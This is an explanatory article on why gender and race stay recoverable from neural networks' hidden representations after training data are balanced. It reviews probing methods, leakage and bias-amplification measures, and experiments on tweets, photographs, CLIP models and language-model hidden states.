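# Why gender and race persist in learned representations after data are balanced, and how they are tested for and removed

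## What a hidden representation is and what balancing a dataset does

Machine-learning systems that classify photographs, messages or job applications often pick up people's gender or race, even when they aren't asked to predict either. A neural network stores this information in its hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output. A common remedy is to balance the training data so that, for example, men and women appear equally often with each answer the network has to learn. Experiments from 2018 onwards still found gender and race in the hidden layers after balancing. This problem is part of the study of fairness in machine learning, which took shape within data mining in the late 2000s. It matters most when a model helps to make decisions about credit, insurance or hiring.

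### Encoder, representation and head

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. The list at a hidden layer is the network's *representation* of the input, also called an embedding. The layers that produce it form the *encoder* h, which maps an input x to a vector h(x). The layers that turn that vector into a prediction form the *head* c, so the whole classifier is f(x) = c(h(x)). The head can use information about the photograph or text only if h(x) contains it, which is why so many researchers study h(x).

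Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, started from ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network already trained to recognise objects in the ImageNet photo collection. They replaced its last layer and trained the resulting image classifier on two tasks. One was to name the objects in photographs from COCO, a dataset with annotations for 80 kinds of object. The other was to name the activity in photographs from imSitu, where each image is labelled with a single verb such as "cooking". These objects and verbs are the *task labels*, which the model learns to predict. The new last layer, called the head, is linear, so its score for "plate" is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation beneath it. One can also take the representation from lower in the network, at its fourth or fifth block of layers.

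Elazar and Goldberg built a text classifier for tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word and updates a vector after each one. The representation was the vector after the last word, which contained 300 numbers, and the head was a small network with one hidden layer. In one task, the label was positive or negative sentiment, which they took from the emojis in each tweet before deleting them. In another, the label was whether the tweet mentioned another user.

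A *protected attribute* is a property, such as gender or race, that a decision should not depend on. Datasets often record these attributes only roughly. Wang and colleagues derived gender from image captions and from annotations of who performs the activity. The race labels for the tweets came from an earlier model that used the author's location and choice of words, with African-American English as a proxy for Black authors and Standard American English as a proxy for white authors. Elazar and Goldberg acknowledge that this ties race to language more closely than is usual for a protected attribute, so any figure for race in those data partly reflects dialect.

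### Probes and leakage

To find out whether a representation contains a protected attribute, researchers train a second classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the attribute from it. Both of these papers call the probe an attacker. After they finish training the sentiment model, Elazar and Goldberg run every tweet through the encoder, store the resulting vectors, and train the probe on each vector paired with its attribute. The probe has no access to the encoder or the words. If it predicts the attribute better than chance on tweets it was not trained on, the attribute has leaked into the representation.

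*Leakage* is the amount by which the probe's accuracy exceeds chance. Papers often report the probe's raw accuracy as leakage, in which case 50% means no leakage between two groups of equal size. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but a probe may fail only because it is too weak, so Wang and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

Their probe predicts gender from the model's output scores rather than from a hidden layer, and they compare it with a second probe that is given only the true task labels. They call the first probe's accuracy *model leakage* and the second's *dataset leakage*. The second measure is needed because the labels alone can indicate gender. Plates in COCO, for example, appear more often with women, so even a perfect plate detector's output carries some information about the gender of the person in the picture.

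Many later studies report *AUROC* instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If a probe for "woman" gives three women scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two men scores of 0.7 and 0.2, the woman scores higher in four of the six woman-man pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC needs no cut-off between "woman" and "man", and giving everyone the same score yields 0.5 even if one group is much larger.

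### Three things called balance

*Equal group sizes* is the simplest sense of the word. The following 200 tweets have it, with the proportions that Elazar and Goldberg used for their unbalanced sentiment and gender example:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Women | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of positive and negative tweets. But the author's gender predicts the sentiment correctly 80% of the time, so training encourages the network to use gender.

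*Equal co-occurrence* removes that reward. Each task label now occurs equally often with each gender:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Women | 50 | 50 | 100 |

This is what "balanced data" means when nobody specifies further. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, a study of models that learn from images paired with captions, put a number on each kind of imbalance. *Representation bias* is the gap between a group's share of the data and a target share. *Association bias* is the largest difference between groups in how often a label occurs. With a target of one half, both tables have a representation bias of zero, but the association bias is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the first and zero in the second. (The "representation" in that term means how well a group is represented in the data and has nothing to do with hidden layers.)

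There are several ways to get from one table to the other: discard examples from the overfull cells, duplicate examples in the thin ones, or give each example a weight. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, describe them all as approximations to one operation, which multiplies the probability of each combination of label y and attribute a by

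P(y) · P(a) / P(y, a).

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives a toy example in which ten people apply for jobs, and employers accept four of the five men and two of the five women. Each accepted woman gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.5 and each accepted man 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75, so the weighted acceptances total three for each sex. The same formula gives each sex a weighted total of two rejections. This makes the label and attribute statistically independent without changing the size of either group. If there were three times as many men as women, the weighted data would keep that ratio but have equal acceptance rates.

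Photographs with many labels are harder to balance. Wang and colleagues required that no label occur with one gender more than α times as often as with the other, and lowered α towards 1. Each imSitu image has one verb, so they could balance the dataset by dropping surplus images of the more frequent gender. A COCO image contains several objects, so deleting it to even out one label can unbalance another, and the lowest α they reached was 1.08. Balancing reduced COCO's training set from 16,225 images of men and 6,601 of women to 3,078 of each, about a quarter of the total. imSitu kept about 60% of its images.

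*A balanced probe set* concerns the test and not the model. Take an encoder that has learned sentiment well from the 80/20 tweets. Its representation contains sentiment, as it should. A probe for gender could then learn the rule "positive means man" and never touch any trace of gender in the vector. How well that rule does depends entirely on the examples the probe is tested on:

| Data for the probe | Men, positive | Men, negative | Women, positive | Women, negative | Correct under "positive means man" |
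|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as the training data | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 160 of 200 |
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 of 200 |

For this reason, Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their probe on balanced data even when the encoder's training data were unbalanced. Wang and colleagues took the weaker precaution of giving their probes equal numbers of men and women. This prevents a probe from scoring 71% on COCO by always predicting "man", but the probe can still use the association between objects and gender. They rely on their comparison with dataset leakage to account for that association.

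### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Leakage describes what one can recover from a model. Fairness criteria describe its decisions, and two of them recur throughout this literature. Write A for the protected attribute, Y for the true task label and Ŷ for the prediction, each 0 or 1. *Demographic parity* requires that both groups receive the positive prediction equally often:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

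*Equalized odds* requires this separately among people whose true label is positive and among people whose true label is negative, so that both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds to address two problems with demographic parity. First, a bank could satisfy demographic parity by lending to qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Balancing the data removes the second problem, because the label Y is then independent of the group A, and a perfect predictor satisfies both demographic parity and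 equalized odds.

One can also require the representation h(X) itself to be independent of A, a condition that Schrouff and colleagues list beside the criteria for outputs. Any head then satisfies demographic parity, because h(X) is its only input. Equalized odds does not follow, although Elazar and Goldberg argue that it does in their balanced setup. For example, suppose the representation of the tweets in the balanced table above is a single digit, which the head passes on as its prediction. If the digit matches the true sentiment for 90% of the men's tweets and 60% of the women's, it equals 1 for 45 + 5 = 50 of the men's tweets and 30 + 20 = 50 of the women's. It therefore carries no information about gender and demographic parity holds, but the true positive rates are 90% for men and 60% for women. Among the positive tweets alone, a 1 makes it more likely that the writer is a man. The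 information about A that a representation carries among cases with the same task label is called *conditional leakage*, and a probe that pools all the labels can miss it completely.

### What people expected before 2018

Up to 2017 there were two obvious remedies. One was to leave the protected attribute out of the inputs, which Hardt and colleagues call "fairness through unawareness". It is hard to tell how many researchers believed in it, since they mostly mention it in papers as a naive approach to reject. The other was to balance the data, which had serious defenders. Kamiran and Calders reasoned that a classifier trained on data without discrimination would probably predict without discrimination too.

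They tested both, measuring discrimination as the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, or the demographic parity gap. On American census records of 48,842 people, a decision tree predicting whether income exceeded $50,000 favoured men by 16.48 percentage points. Removing the sex column barely changed the gap, which was then 16.65 points. On Dutch census data, removing the column roughly halved the gap, from 34.91 points to 17.92. Resampling the American records to remove the association between sex and income worked far better than removing the column. With the version that duplicates or drops borderline cases first, the tree's gap fell to 3.32 points, and accuracy fell only from 86.05% to 84.3%.

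This is good evidence for balancing, but only for its effect on predictions. The models were decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and nearest-neighbour rules, none of which learns a hidden representation, so the experiments could not show what information a neural network trained on balanced data would keep in its hidden representation.

Before these experiments, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination aware data mining*, studied decision rules extracted from databases and showed that removing every discriminatory attribute is not enough when background knowledge is available. Their example is redlining, the practice of refusing service to whole neighbourhoods. A rule that denies credit in a certain postcode does not mention race, but combined with the fact that most people in that postcode are Black, it becomes a rule about race. *Data mining for discrimination discovery*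 (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2010) gives a method for detecting such indirect discrimination by combining the extracted rules with outside information such as census data. The postcode is a *proxy feature*, which correlates with the protected attribute without being it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses the term "redundant encodings" of group membership, and Google Research's *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning* (2016) adds that several harmless-looking attributes can together form a proxy.

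If the remaining inputs still encode the attribute, one option is to transform them until they no longer do. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) proposes learning such a transformation. The method places prototypes, which are points in the input space, and represents each person by their probability of belonging to each prototype. Nearer prototypes have higher probabilities. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms: the difference between the two groups' average probabilities for each prototype, the error in reconstructing the original data from the prototypes, and the error in predicting the task label. An impartial party would build this representation, and a vendor could then train any classifier on it without being able to discriminate.

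The mathematics does not fully support that last promise. The first error term equalises averages, so a linear head will give both groups the same average score. But individuals in each group may still be distributed differently around that average, and a vendor who receives the full list of probabilities could exploit the difference. Still, the paper shifted the demand for fairness from the decision to the representation, and neural-network methods pursued the same aim from 2015. These included adversarial training, in which the encoder is trained to make a second network fail at predicting the attribute.

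## Experiments of 2018 and 2019 on balanced text and images

In two experiments, a probe could still recover a protected attribute, such as gender, from networks trained on balanced data, even though the attribute does not help such networks predict the label. Elazar and Goldberg ran one on tweets in 2018. Wang and colleagues ran the other on photographs, in a paper first released in 2018 and published in 2019. It is less clear how much balancing helped, especially for the photographs, where the best-known result depends on which quantity is subtracted from which.

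### Race, gender and age in balanced tweets

For race, Elazar and Goldberg used about 176,000 tweets from DIAL, a corpus of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users, keeping only tweets whose race label had a confidence above 80%. For gender and age, they used about 170,000 tweets from PAN16, a corpus of 436 Twitter users. Its annotators worked out each user's gender and age group mainly from LinkedIn profiles, names and photographs.

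They first trained the network to predict each protected attribute directly, to find out how much of it the tweets contain. Then they trained it on the sentiment or mention task and probed the final LSTM vector. They also repeated the experiment with unbalanced training data, while keeping the probe's own data balanced. These are the accuracies for the protected attribute, in per cent, where chance is 50:

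| Task the encoder learned | Attribute | Direct training on the attribute | Probe, balanced data | Probe, unbalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| Mention | Race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 73.8 |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| Mention | Age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 59.7 |

Every figure for balanced data is well above chance. The probe's test set had 10,000 tweets, so the sampling error on an accuracy near 50% is about half a point, assuming the tweets are independent. The network trained only to detect mentions kept a great deal of information about race. A probe on it predicted race 21.5 points above chance, compared with 33.9 points for a classifier trained directly to predict race.

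Balancing reduced leakage, but very unevenly. In the sentiment model, it cut the leakage of race from 23.5 points above chance to 14.5. In the mention model, it cut it only from 23.8 to 21.5, and for age it made almost no difference. Accuracy on sentiment was 79.5% with unbalanced data and 67.4% with balanced data, as one would expect if the network trained on unbalanced data was using race as a clue to sentiment. The leakage that remains after balancing must have some other source, since neither race nor gender predicts the task label any more.

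Elazar and Goldberg also probed DeepMoji, an encoder that other people were already using. It had learned from 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis suits a sentence, and its developers offered it as a general-purpose encoder for sentiment, emotion and sarcasm. Probes on its vectors recovered race with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age with 67.1%. Nobody had balanced DeepMoji's training data, and people of different ages and backgrounds use different emojis, so these results don't test balancing. But the figures for race and age are higher than those from direct training, which Elazar and Goldberg describe as an upper bound on leakage. So direct training gives an upper bound only for a small network trained on a modest number of tweets.

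PAN16 contains hundreds of tweets by each author, so the probes for gender and age might have learned the habits and favourite topics of those particular people. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-authored, repeated the mention experiment and tested the probes on PAN16 authors who were absent from the training data. The probes still reached 56.8% for gender and 67.9% for age, so they hadn't simply memorised individuals. The same probes were less accurate on other collections. They reached 50.9% for gender on tweets by 100 newly chosen authors, and between 50.3% and 51.0% for both attributes on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media.

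"Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited" (2019) concluded that the leakage consisted of correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions on new text. On this reading, the probes had found real correlations in PAN16, but none that hold in general for men and women or for younger and older people. I think the evidence supports only part of this conclusion.

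Barrett and colleagues trained every probe on PAN16 and used the new tweets only for evaluation. A probe trained on vectors from the new tweets might have found gender there in a different form. Still, the 60.1% is best read as applying to PAN16, not to English tweets in general. They did not retest race. Memorised authors are less of a concern for race because the DIAL corpus has so many users, but its race labels partly reflect dialect.

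Researchers still use these tweets. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, a 2026 paper, includes both DIAL tasks among its benchmarks. In its version of the sentiment data, always guessing the more common race gives 63.1% accuracy, so its probe accuracies aren't comparable with the 64.5% from 2018.

### Four measures of leakage in photographs

Wang and colleagues started from *bias amplification*, the tendency of a model to exaggerate associations in its training data. In imSitu, women appear cooking twice as often as men, and models trained on those photographs predicted cooking for women three times as often as for men. Earlier work had measured amplification in models that predict gender along with the activity. Wang and colleagues wanted a measure that also works for models that never predict gender and can detect a problem even when the labels are balanced. They built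 it from the accuracies of several probes.

For n images, where image i has true labels Yᵢ and shows a person of gender gᵢ, the *dataset leakage* found by a probe f is

λ_D = (1/n) Σ 1[f(Yᵢ) = gᵢ],

where 1[…] equals 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one.

*Accuracy-adjusted dataset leakage* allows for the fact that models make mistakes. A model that misses half the plates gives away less through its plate predictions than the true labels do. So Wang and colleagues flip true labels at random until the labels are only as accurate as the model. They measure accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the model finds. If r(Yᵢ, F) stands for the labels after flipping them down to an F1 score of F, then

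λ_D(F) = (1/n) Σ 1[f(r(Yᵢ, F)) = gᵢ].

*Model leakage* replaces the true labels with the model's outputs Ŷᵢ and uses a new probe:

λ_M(F) = (1/n) Σ 1[f(Ŷᵢ) = gᵢ],

where F is now the model's own F1 score. *Bias amplification* is the difference between the two quantities at the same F1 score:

Δ = λ_M(F) − λ_D(F).

On the full COCO dataset, a probe predicts gender from the true object labels with 67.72% accuracy. A model trained on this dataset has an F1 score of 53.75, and flipping true labels until their F1 score matches the model's lowers the probe's accuracy to 60.53%. A probe on the model's outputs is 70.46% accurate, so the amplification is 70.46 − 60.53 = 9.93 points.

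Here are the results for the full datasets and for three stages of balancing, where α is the largest ratio allowed between the genders for any label:

| Training data | Dataset leakage | Adjusted dataset leakage | Model leakage | Amplification | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, full | 67.72 | 60.53 | 70.46 | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| COCO, α = 3 | 62.00 | 57.50 | 67.78 | 10.28 | 52.60 |
| COCO, α = 2 | 56.77 | 54.72 | 64.45 | 9.73 | 51.95 |
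| COCO, α = 1.08 | 53.15 | 52.85 | 63.22 | 10.37 | 42.89 |
| imSitu, full | 68.26 | 56.46 | 76.93 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| imSitu, α = 3 | 68.11 | 55.98 | 75.79 | 19.81 | 37.64 |
| imSitu, α = 2 | 68.15 | 55.74 | 75.46 | 19.72 | 36.41 |
| imSitu, α = 1 | 53.99 | 53.20 | 74.83 | 21.63 | 33.94 |

### Did balancing help?

Wang and colleagues concluded that balancing does not meaningfully reduce amplification. They suspected that the models rely on unlabelled features. They then tried adversarial training, which reduced the leakage further but did not remove it, much as Elazar and Goldberg had found.

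The imSitu results support their conclusion. Balancing lowered dataset leakage from 68.3% to 54.0%, so gender can hardly be predicted from the verbs any more, but model leakage fell only from 76.9% to 74.8%. The probe must therefore have relied mostly on something other than the association between gender and the labelled activities to identify men and women from the model's outputs.

On COCO, by contrast, balancing reduced model leakage from 70.5% to 63.2%, removing about a third of the probe's advantage over chance. That is progress if the goal is to keep gender out of the model's outputs. Amplification, the leakage beyond what the labels can account for, stayed near 10 points because balancing also lowered the adjusted dataset leakage by 7.7 points, close to the 7.2-point drop in model leakage.

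The balanced training sets were also smaller, so models trained on them may leak less because they learned less. On COCO, the F1 score dropped by almost 11 points. Wang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on an unbalanced set of the same reduced size, which would have separated the effect of balancing from that of size. The intermediate splits help a little to separate them. With α = 2, COCO kept about two thirds of its images and the F1 score was still 51.95, yet model leakage had already fallen by 6 points. The last step removed 60% of the remaining images and lowered leakage by only another 1.2 points. Most of the drop in leakage on COCO therefore probably comes from balancing.

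The size of the dataset can also affect the probe's result. In a separate check on the full COCO data, Wang and colleagues varied the probe's design and the number of training images. Most versions scored within two points of one another, but the version trained on a quarter of the data reached 68.54% instead of 70.46%. If the balanced model's probe was also trained on only about a quarter as many examples, that model's true leakage is somewhat higher than 63.2%.

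These probes use the network's output scores rather than a hidden layer, so the figures are conservative estimates of how much can be recovered from the representation. Because the network computes its scores from the last hidden layer, an ideal probe on that layer would do at least as well as an ideal probe on the scores.

### Criticism of the amplification measure

The same detail complicates the amplification figure. The model's probe receives scores, which can take any value, while the dataset's probe receives only whether each label is present or absent. If a photograph of a kitchen contains no oven and the model scores "oven" just below the cut-off, the model's decision is correct. But the high score still helps the probe recognise a kitchen, which a label of "no oven" would not do. Some of the 10 or 20 points may therefore reflect the richer format of the scores, and would appear even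 if the model treated men and women alike.

Random flipping also imitates model errors poorly. If a network mistakes a fork for a knife, its label still suggests a dining table, whereas a random flip may turn the fork into a surfboard. The flipped labels therefore lose more information about the scene than the model's real errors do, which makes amplification look larger. Without the flipping adjustment, amplification on COCO would be 2.7 points for the full data and 10.1 for the balanced data, and balancing would appear to make amplification much worse. The claim that amplification stays the same depends on this adjustment, but the fall in model leakage does not.

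Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, objected that the leakage measure works on all the labels at once, so one can't trace the result to particular objects. Most of their criticism concerns the older measure from 2017, which counts how often a gender and an object occur together in a model's predictions. If a model predicts too many men with keyboards, the error may be in predicting the gender or the object. In the COCO predictions they examined, the problem was in the gender predictor. The model labelled 78% of the people with keyboards as men, when the true figure was 70%, but it found keyboards less often than it should have in pictures of men.

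Their replacement keeps the two directions apart. For a group a and a task t, the change from attribute to task is

P(T̂ = 1 | A = a) − P(T = 1 | A = a),

where T is the true label and T̂ the predicted one. The change from task to attribute is

P(Â = a | T = 1) − P(A = a | T = 1).

For each pair of group and task, the measure adds the change if the two occur together more often than chance in the training data and subtracts it otherwise, then averages over all pairs.

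This works for unbalanced data but not for balanced data. Suppose half of the men and half of the women in a dataset are painting, and a model predicts painting for 70% of the women and 30% of the men. The change from the data to the predictions is +0.2 for women and −0.2 for men. Neither group has a positive association with painting in the data, so the measure subtracts both changes, and they cancel. Directional amplification is therefore zero, even though the model has created a 40-point gap between women and men.

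Wang and Russakovsky also warned that fairness measures can vary a lot between training runs that are equally accurate. In their survey of recent fairness papers, 25 of 48 reported such measures without error bars. Wang and colleagues did give a margin for model leakage, ±1.1 points for balanced COCO. The amplification values on COCO range from 9.7 to 10.4, so they show no trend.

In *DPA*, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) try to combine the strengths of the two approaches. Like Wang and colleagues, they train probes, but they use one set to predict the task from the attribute and another to predict the attribute from the task. They then divide the difference between model bias and dataset bias by the sum of the two. A rise from 0 in the dataset to 0.05 in the model scores 1, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 scores about 0.03. Plain subtraction would score both as 0.05, although introducing bias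 where the data had none seems more serious.

They also applied the 2019 measure to new balanced subsets and got a very different result from the original. On balanced COCO, leakage amplification was 0.0006, compared with 0.0368 on their unbalanced subset. On balanced imSitu, it was practically zero for all nine networks they tried. They used other networks and only 12 of COCO's objects, so this wasn't a repeat of the 2019 experiment, but it suggests that the well-known 10 and 20 points depend on the particular set-up.

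Tokas and colleagues still found signs of gender bias after balancing. They trained a network to predict gender as well as objects, and covered more and more of the person in each picture. The share of the gender prediction that came from the rest of the image rose from 45.7% to 49.3%. Their own measure rose from 0.023 to 0.104, while the directional measure stayed at exactly zero.

### Balancing a billion captioned images

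Alabdulmohsin and colleagues avoided the problem of shrinking datasets by working on a far larger scale. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs. A CLIP model has one encoder for images and another for text, and learns to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors. They trained some on the original data and others on data from which they had removed the correlation between perceived gender and occupation. Removing it required discarding only about 10% of the examples.

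Balancing made the models associate occupations less strongly with one gender, but much of the association remained. The clearest figures come from SigLIP, a newer variant trained on 10 billion examples. The researchers showed it a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and asked which of them had a given occupation, such as nurse. For the occupation with the largest gender gap, balancing reduced the gap from 38.8 points to 29.9 on one set of faces, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a set of more varied photographs. Accuracy had fallen on COCO in 2019, but SigLIP's accuracy at naming the object in ImageNet photographs, without further training, rose from 77.0% to 77.5%.

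The model's general tendency to favour "man" over "woman" for pictures with no evidence of gender depended mostly on the last data it was trained on, even if these made up only a tenth of its training. Its associations between gender and occupation changed gradually, in proportion to the time spent on balanced data. A short round of balanced training at the end can therefore correct the general tendency, but does much less to reduce stereotypes about jobs.

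Some of the models were also trained on data balanced for proxies, such as computers and briefcases. This reduced the general preference for one gender in the larger models, but made the associations with occupations worse. The researchers think the extra constraints compete with the original ones when no selection of the data can satisfy them all.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues then tested whether the models could still recognise gender by having them label each picture "man" or "woman". They found no statistically significant difference between models trained on original and on balanced data. That doesn't prove the models were equally accurate, but there is no sign that balancing removed this ability. The researchers wanted to keep it, because a model that can't distinguish men from women can't match a caption about a mother to the right picture.

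In medical imaging, a model trained on balanced data often serves as the point of comparison. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, use one to audit other models, such as those that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They compare the image regions that the audited and balanced models rely on, and check whether the audited model's regions resemble those of a model trained to predict sex. A balanced model is a sensible reference for what a prediction relies on, but the experiments on tweets and photographs suggest that its hidden layers may still contain information about sex.

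### Race in the hidden states of a language model

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) applied the probing method to a large language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They balanced the probe's data but not the data used to fine-tune the model, so the study doesn't test balanced training. It does show how much information about race a probe can recover from a current model's vectors when unequal group sizes can't raise the probe's accuracy.

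The model summarised patients' hospital stays from clinical notes. Hospitals might keep the vectors it computes along the way for search or auditing, even where access to the notes is restricted. The researchers took each patient's race from the hospital's administrative records, in five categories, and left that field out of the prompt. They trained probes on 20,000 cases and tested them on 2,500, with equal numbers from each category, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

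Probes identified race about 22% to 24% of the time from the hidden state at the last word-piece of the prompt, and about 27% to 35% of the time from the average of the hidden states across the whole prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest that small clues to race are spread throughout the notes and that averaging combines them. Instructing the model to be neutral about demographics made little difference.

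They then fine-tuned the model with adversarial training applied to the last hidden state. At the best point in training, a linear probe on that vector scored 20.3% and a nonlinear one 20.6%, neither distinguishable from chance. With further training, both rose back to nearly 23%. The averaged vector barely changed, and a linear probe on it still scored about 32%. When they applied the adversarial training to the averaged vector instead, the lowest score they could get was 30.8%.

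Finally, a classifier trained to guess the patient's race from the finished summaries was right 29.9% of the time on the adversarially trained model's summaries and 29.8% of the time on those written by clinicians.

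## Why balanced labels leave gender and race in the representation

Balancing a dataset changes how often each combination of label and attribute occurs, but not what the inputs in each combination look like. For example, when a dataset is balanced by weighting, every photograph of a woman cooking gets the same weight. The photographs of women cooking so still differ from those of men cooking in all the ways they did before, and a network can learn those differences.

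### What balancing makes independent

Let X be the input, Y the task label and A the protected attribute. The *mutual information* I(A; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about A, and it is zero only if the two are independent. If the input determines the label, as a photograph determines whether someone in it is cooking, then

I(A; X) = I(A; Y) + I(A; X | Y).

The first term on the right, I(A; Y), is the information the label alone gives about the attribute. The second, I(A; X | Y), is the information the input gives about the attribute among cases with the same label. Balancing sets the first term to zero but does not push the second towards zero.

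The representation h(X) can contain any amount of information about A, up to the amount in X. With balanced data, a representation that held only the label would not reveal gender. A network could learn such a representation, but ordinary training doesn't require it, because the training loss depends only on how well the head predicts the label.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 women and 100 men cooking, and some of the photographs also show children:

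| Cooking | Children | No children |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 40 |
| Men | 30 | 70 |

All 200 photographs have the same label, so the label can't be used to tell women from men. But if one number in the representation is high whenever children are present, a probe can predict "woman" for those photographs and "man" for the rest. It will be right for 60 women and 70 men, or 65% of the photographs.

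Training also encourages the network to learn such a number. Suppose the dataset also includes 100 women and 100 men doing other things, with children in 40 of the women's photographs and 10 of the men's. The dataset is still balanced for cooking, but children appear in 90 of the 200 cooking scenes and only 50 of the 200 others, so their presence helps predict cooking. A head that used only this clue would predict cooking for 100 of the 200 women and 40 of the 200 men.

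Wang and colleagues proposed this mechanism to explain why their models still leaked gender after the data were balanced, and gave children and cooking as an example. They did not test whether their networks used children as a clue.

### Cues that nobody labelled

COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object, so nobody can balance anything else in its photographs. Wang and colleagues blacked out the rectangle around every person in the full, unbalanced datasets. A probe on the model's output scores still predicted gender with 64.0% accuracy on COCO, down from 70.5%, and 63.1% on imSitu, down from 76.9%. With true labels degraded to the same F1 score, the accuracies were 58.7% on COCO and 53.1% on imSitu. The difference suggests that some of the remaining leakage comes from the surroundings, although the comparison with degraded labels has the weaknesses already described. Blacking out only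 the faces lowered the probe's accuracy by about one point.

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, searched for such cues systematically in COCO and in OpenImages, another photo collection. They trained classifiers to predict the perceived gender of the people in each photograph, and removed different parts of the image before training. These are their results for COCO:

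| What the classifier received | AUROC for gender |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.934 |
| Person on a black background | 0.927 |
| Photograph with the person's outline filled in | 0.796 |
| List of which of the 80 objects are present | 0.754 |
| Person's silhouette | 0.748 |
| Photograph with a rectangle over the person | 0.708 |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 0.648 |
| Rectangle showing only the person's size and place | 0.580 |
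| Average red, green and blue of the photograph | 0.580 |
| Centre of the person's position | 0.515 |

The average colour of a photograph, just three numbers, is enough to predict the gender of the person in it better than chance. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields, while many of women are close-ups showing lighter skin. Women also take up more of the image, 18% on average compared with 13% for men, and tend to be standing still, while men are more often jumping or playing sport.

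The cues also extend beyond a few stereotyped objects. A classifier given only the presence or absence of ten randomly chosen objects still reached an AUROC of 0.58. The cues carry over between datasets too. A classifier trained on COCO images with rectangles covering the people scored 0.607 on OpenImages photographs masked the same way.

Meister and colleagues repeated the masking experiments on gender-balanced data and got similar results. Their gender groups were equal in size, but this kind of balancing leaves associations between gender and objects in place. Making each of the 80 labelled objects appear equally often with each gender would weaken the clues those objects give about gender, but it would not directly control colour, pose or distance from the camera.

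They also examined a network like the one Wang and colleagues had used to hide the pixels that reveal gender. Of the pixels it hid, 76.8% were in the background. The background fills most of a typical photograph, so this doesn't mean that the cues are denser there, but hiding the cues removes much of the scene.

These classifiers were trained to predict gender, so their scores show which cues are available. A network trained to recognise cooking may ignore many of them, and Meister and colleagues caution that a cue's presence doesn't guarantee that a model will capture it or cause harm by using it.

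### Features that are both useful and revealing

A network could learn to recognise cooking without detecting children, but in other tasks the features it needs also reveal gender or race. In Elazar and Goldberg's tweets, for example, the race labels partly reflect dialect. An encoder that distinguishes happy tweets from angry ones must represent words that differ between the dialects, no matter how evenly the labels are distributed.

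In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several language models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, pairing every profile with the same 40 names. Each set of qualifications therefore occurred equally often with male and female names. The researchers then deleted the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms. A simple classifier based on word counts could still predict the gender of the deleted name, with an AUROC of 0.90 for ChatGPT's résumés, 0.92 for Gemini's and 0.75 for the open-weight Qwen 3 8B's.

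The word that most strongly indicated gender was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which all three models used more for women. For men, ChatGPT favoured the gendered alternative, *Fachmann*. The researchers had merged *Fachmann* with its feminine form, *Fachfrau*, but not with *Fachkraft*. A program that screens applicants has to identify specialists, and the word that identifies them also carries information about gender. The experiment tested the text, not a hidden layer, but any encoder that processes the text has access to the same information. Whether a name was Turkish or German had almost no detectable effect on the text, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54 for the same three models, so the overlap between job-relevant and demographic information depends on the attribute and the language.

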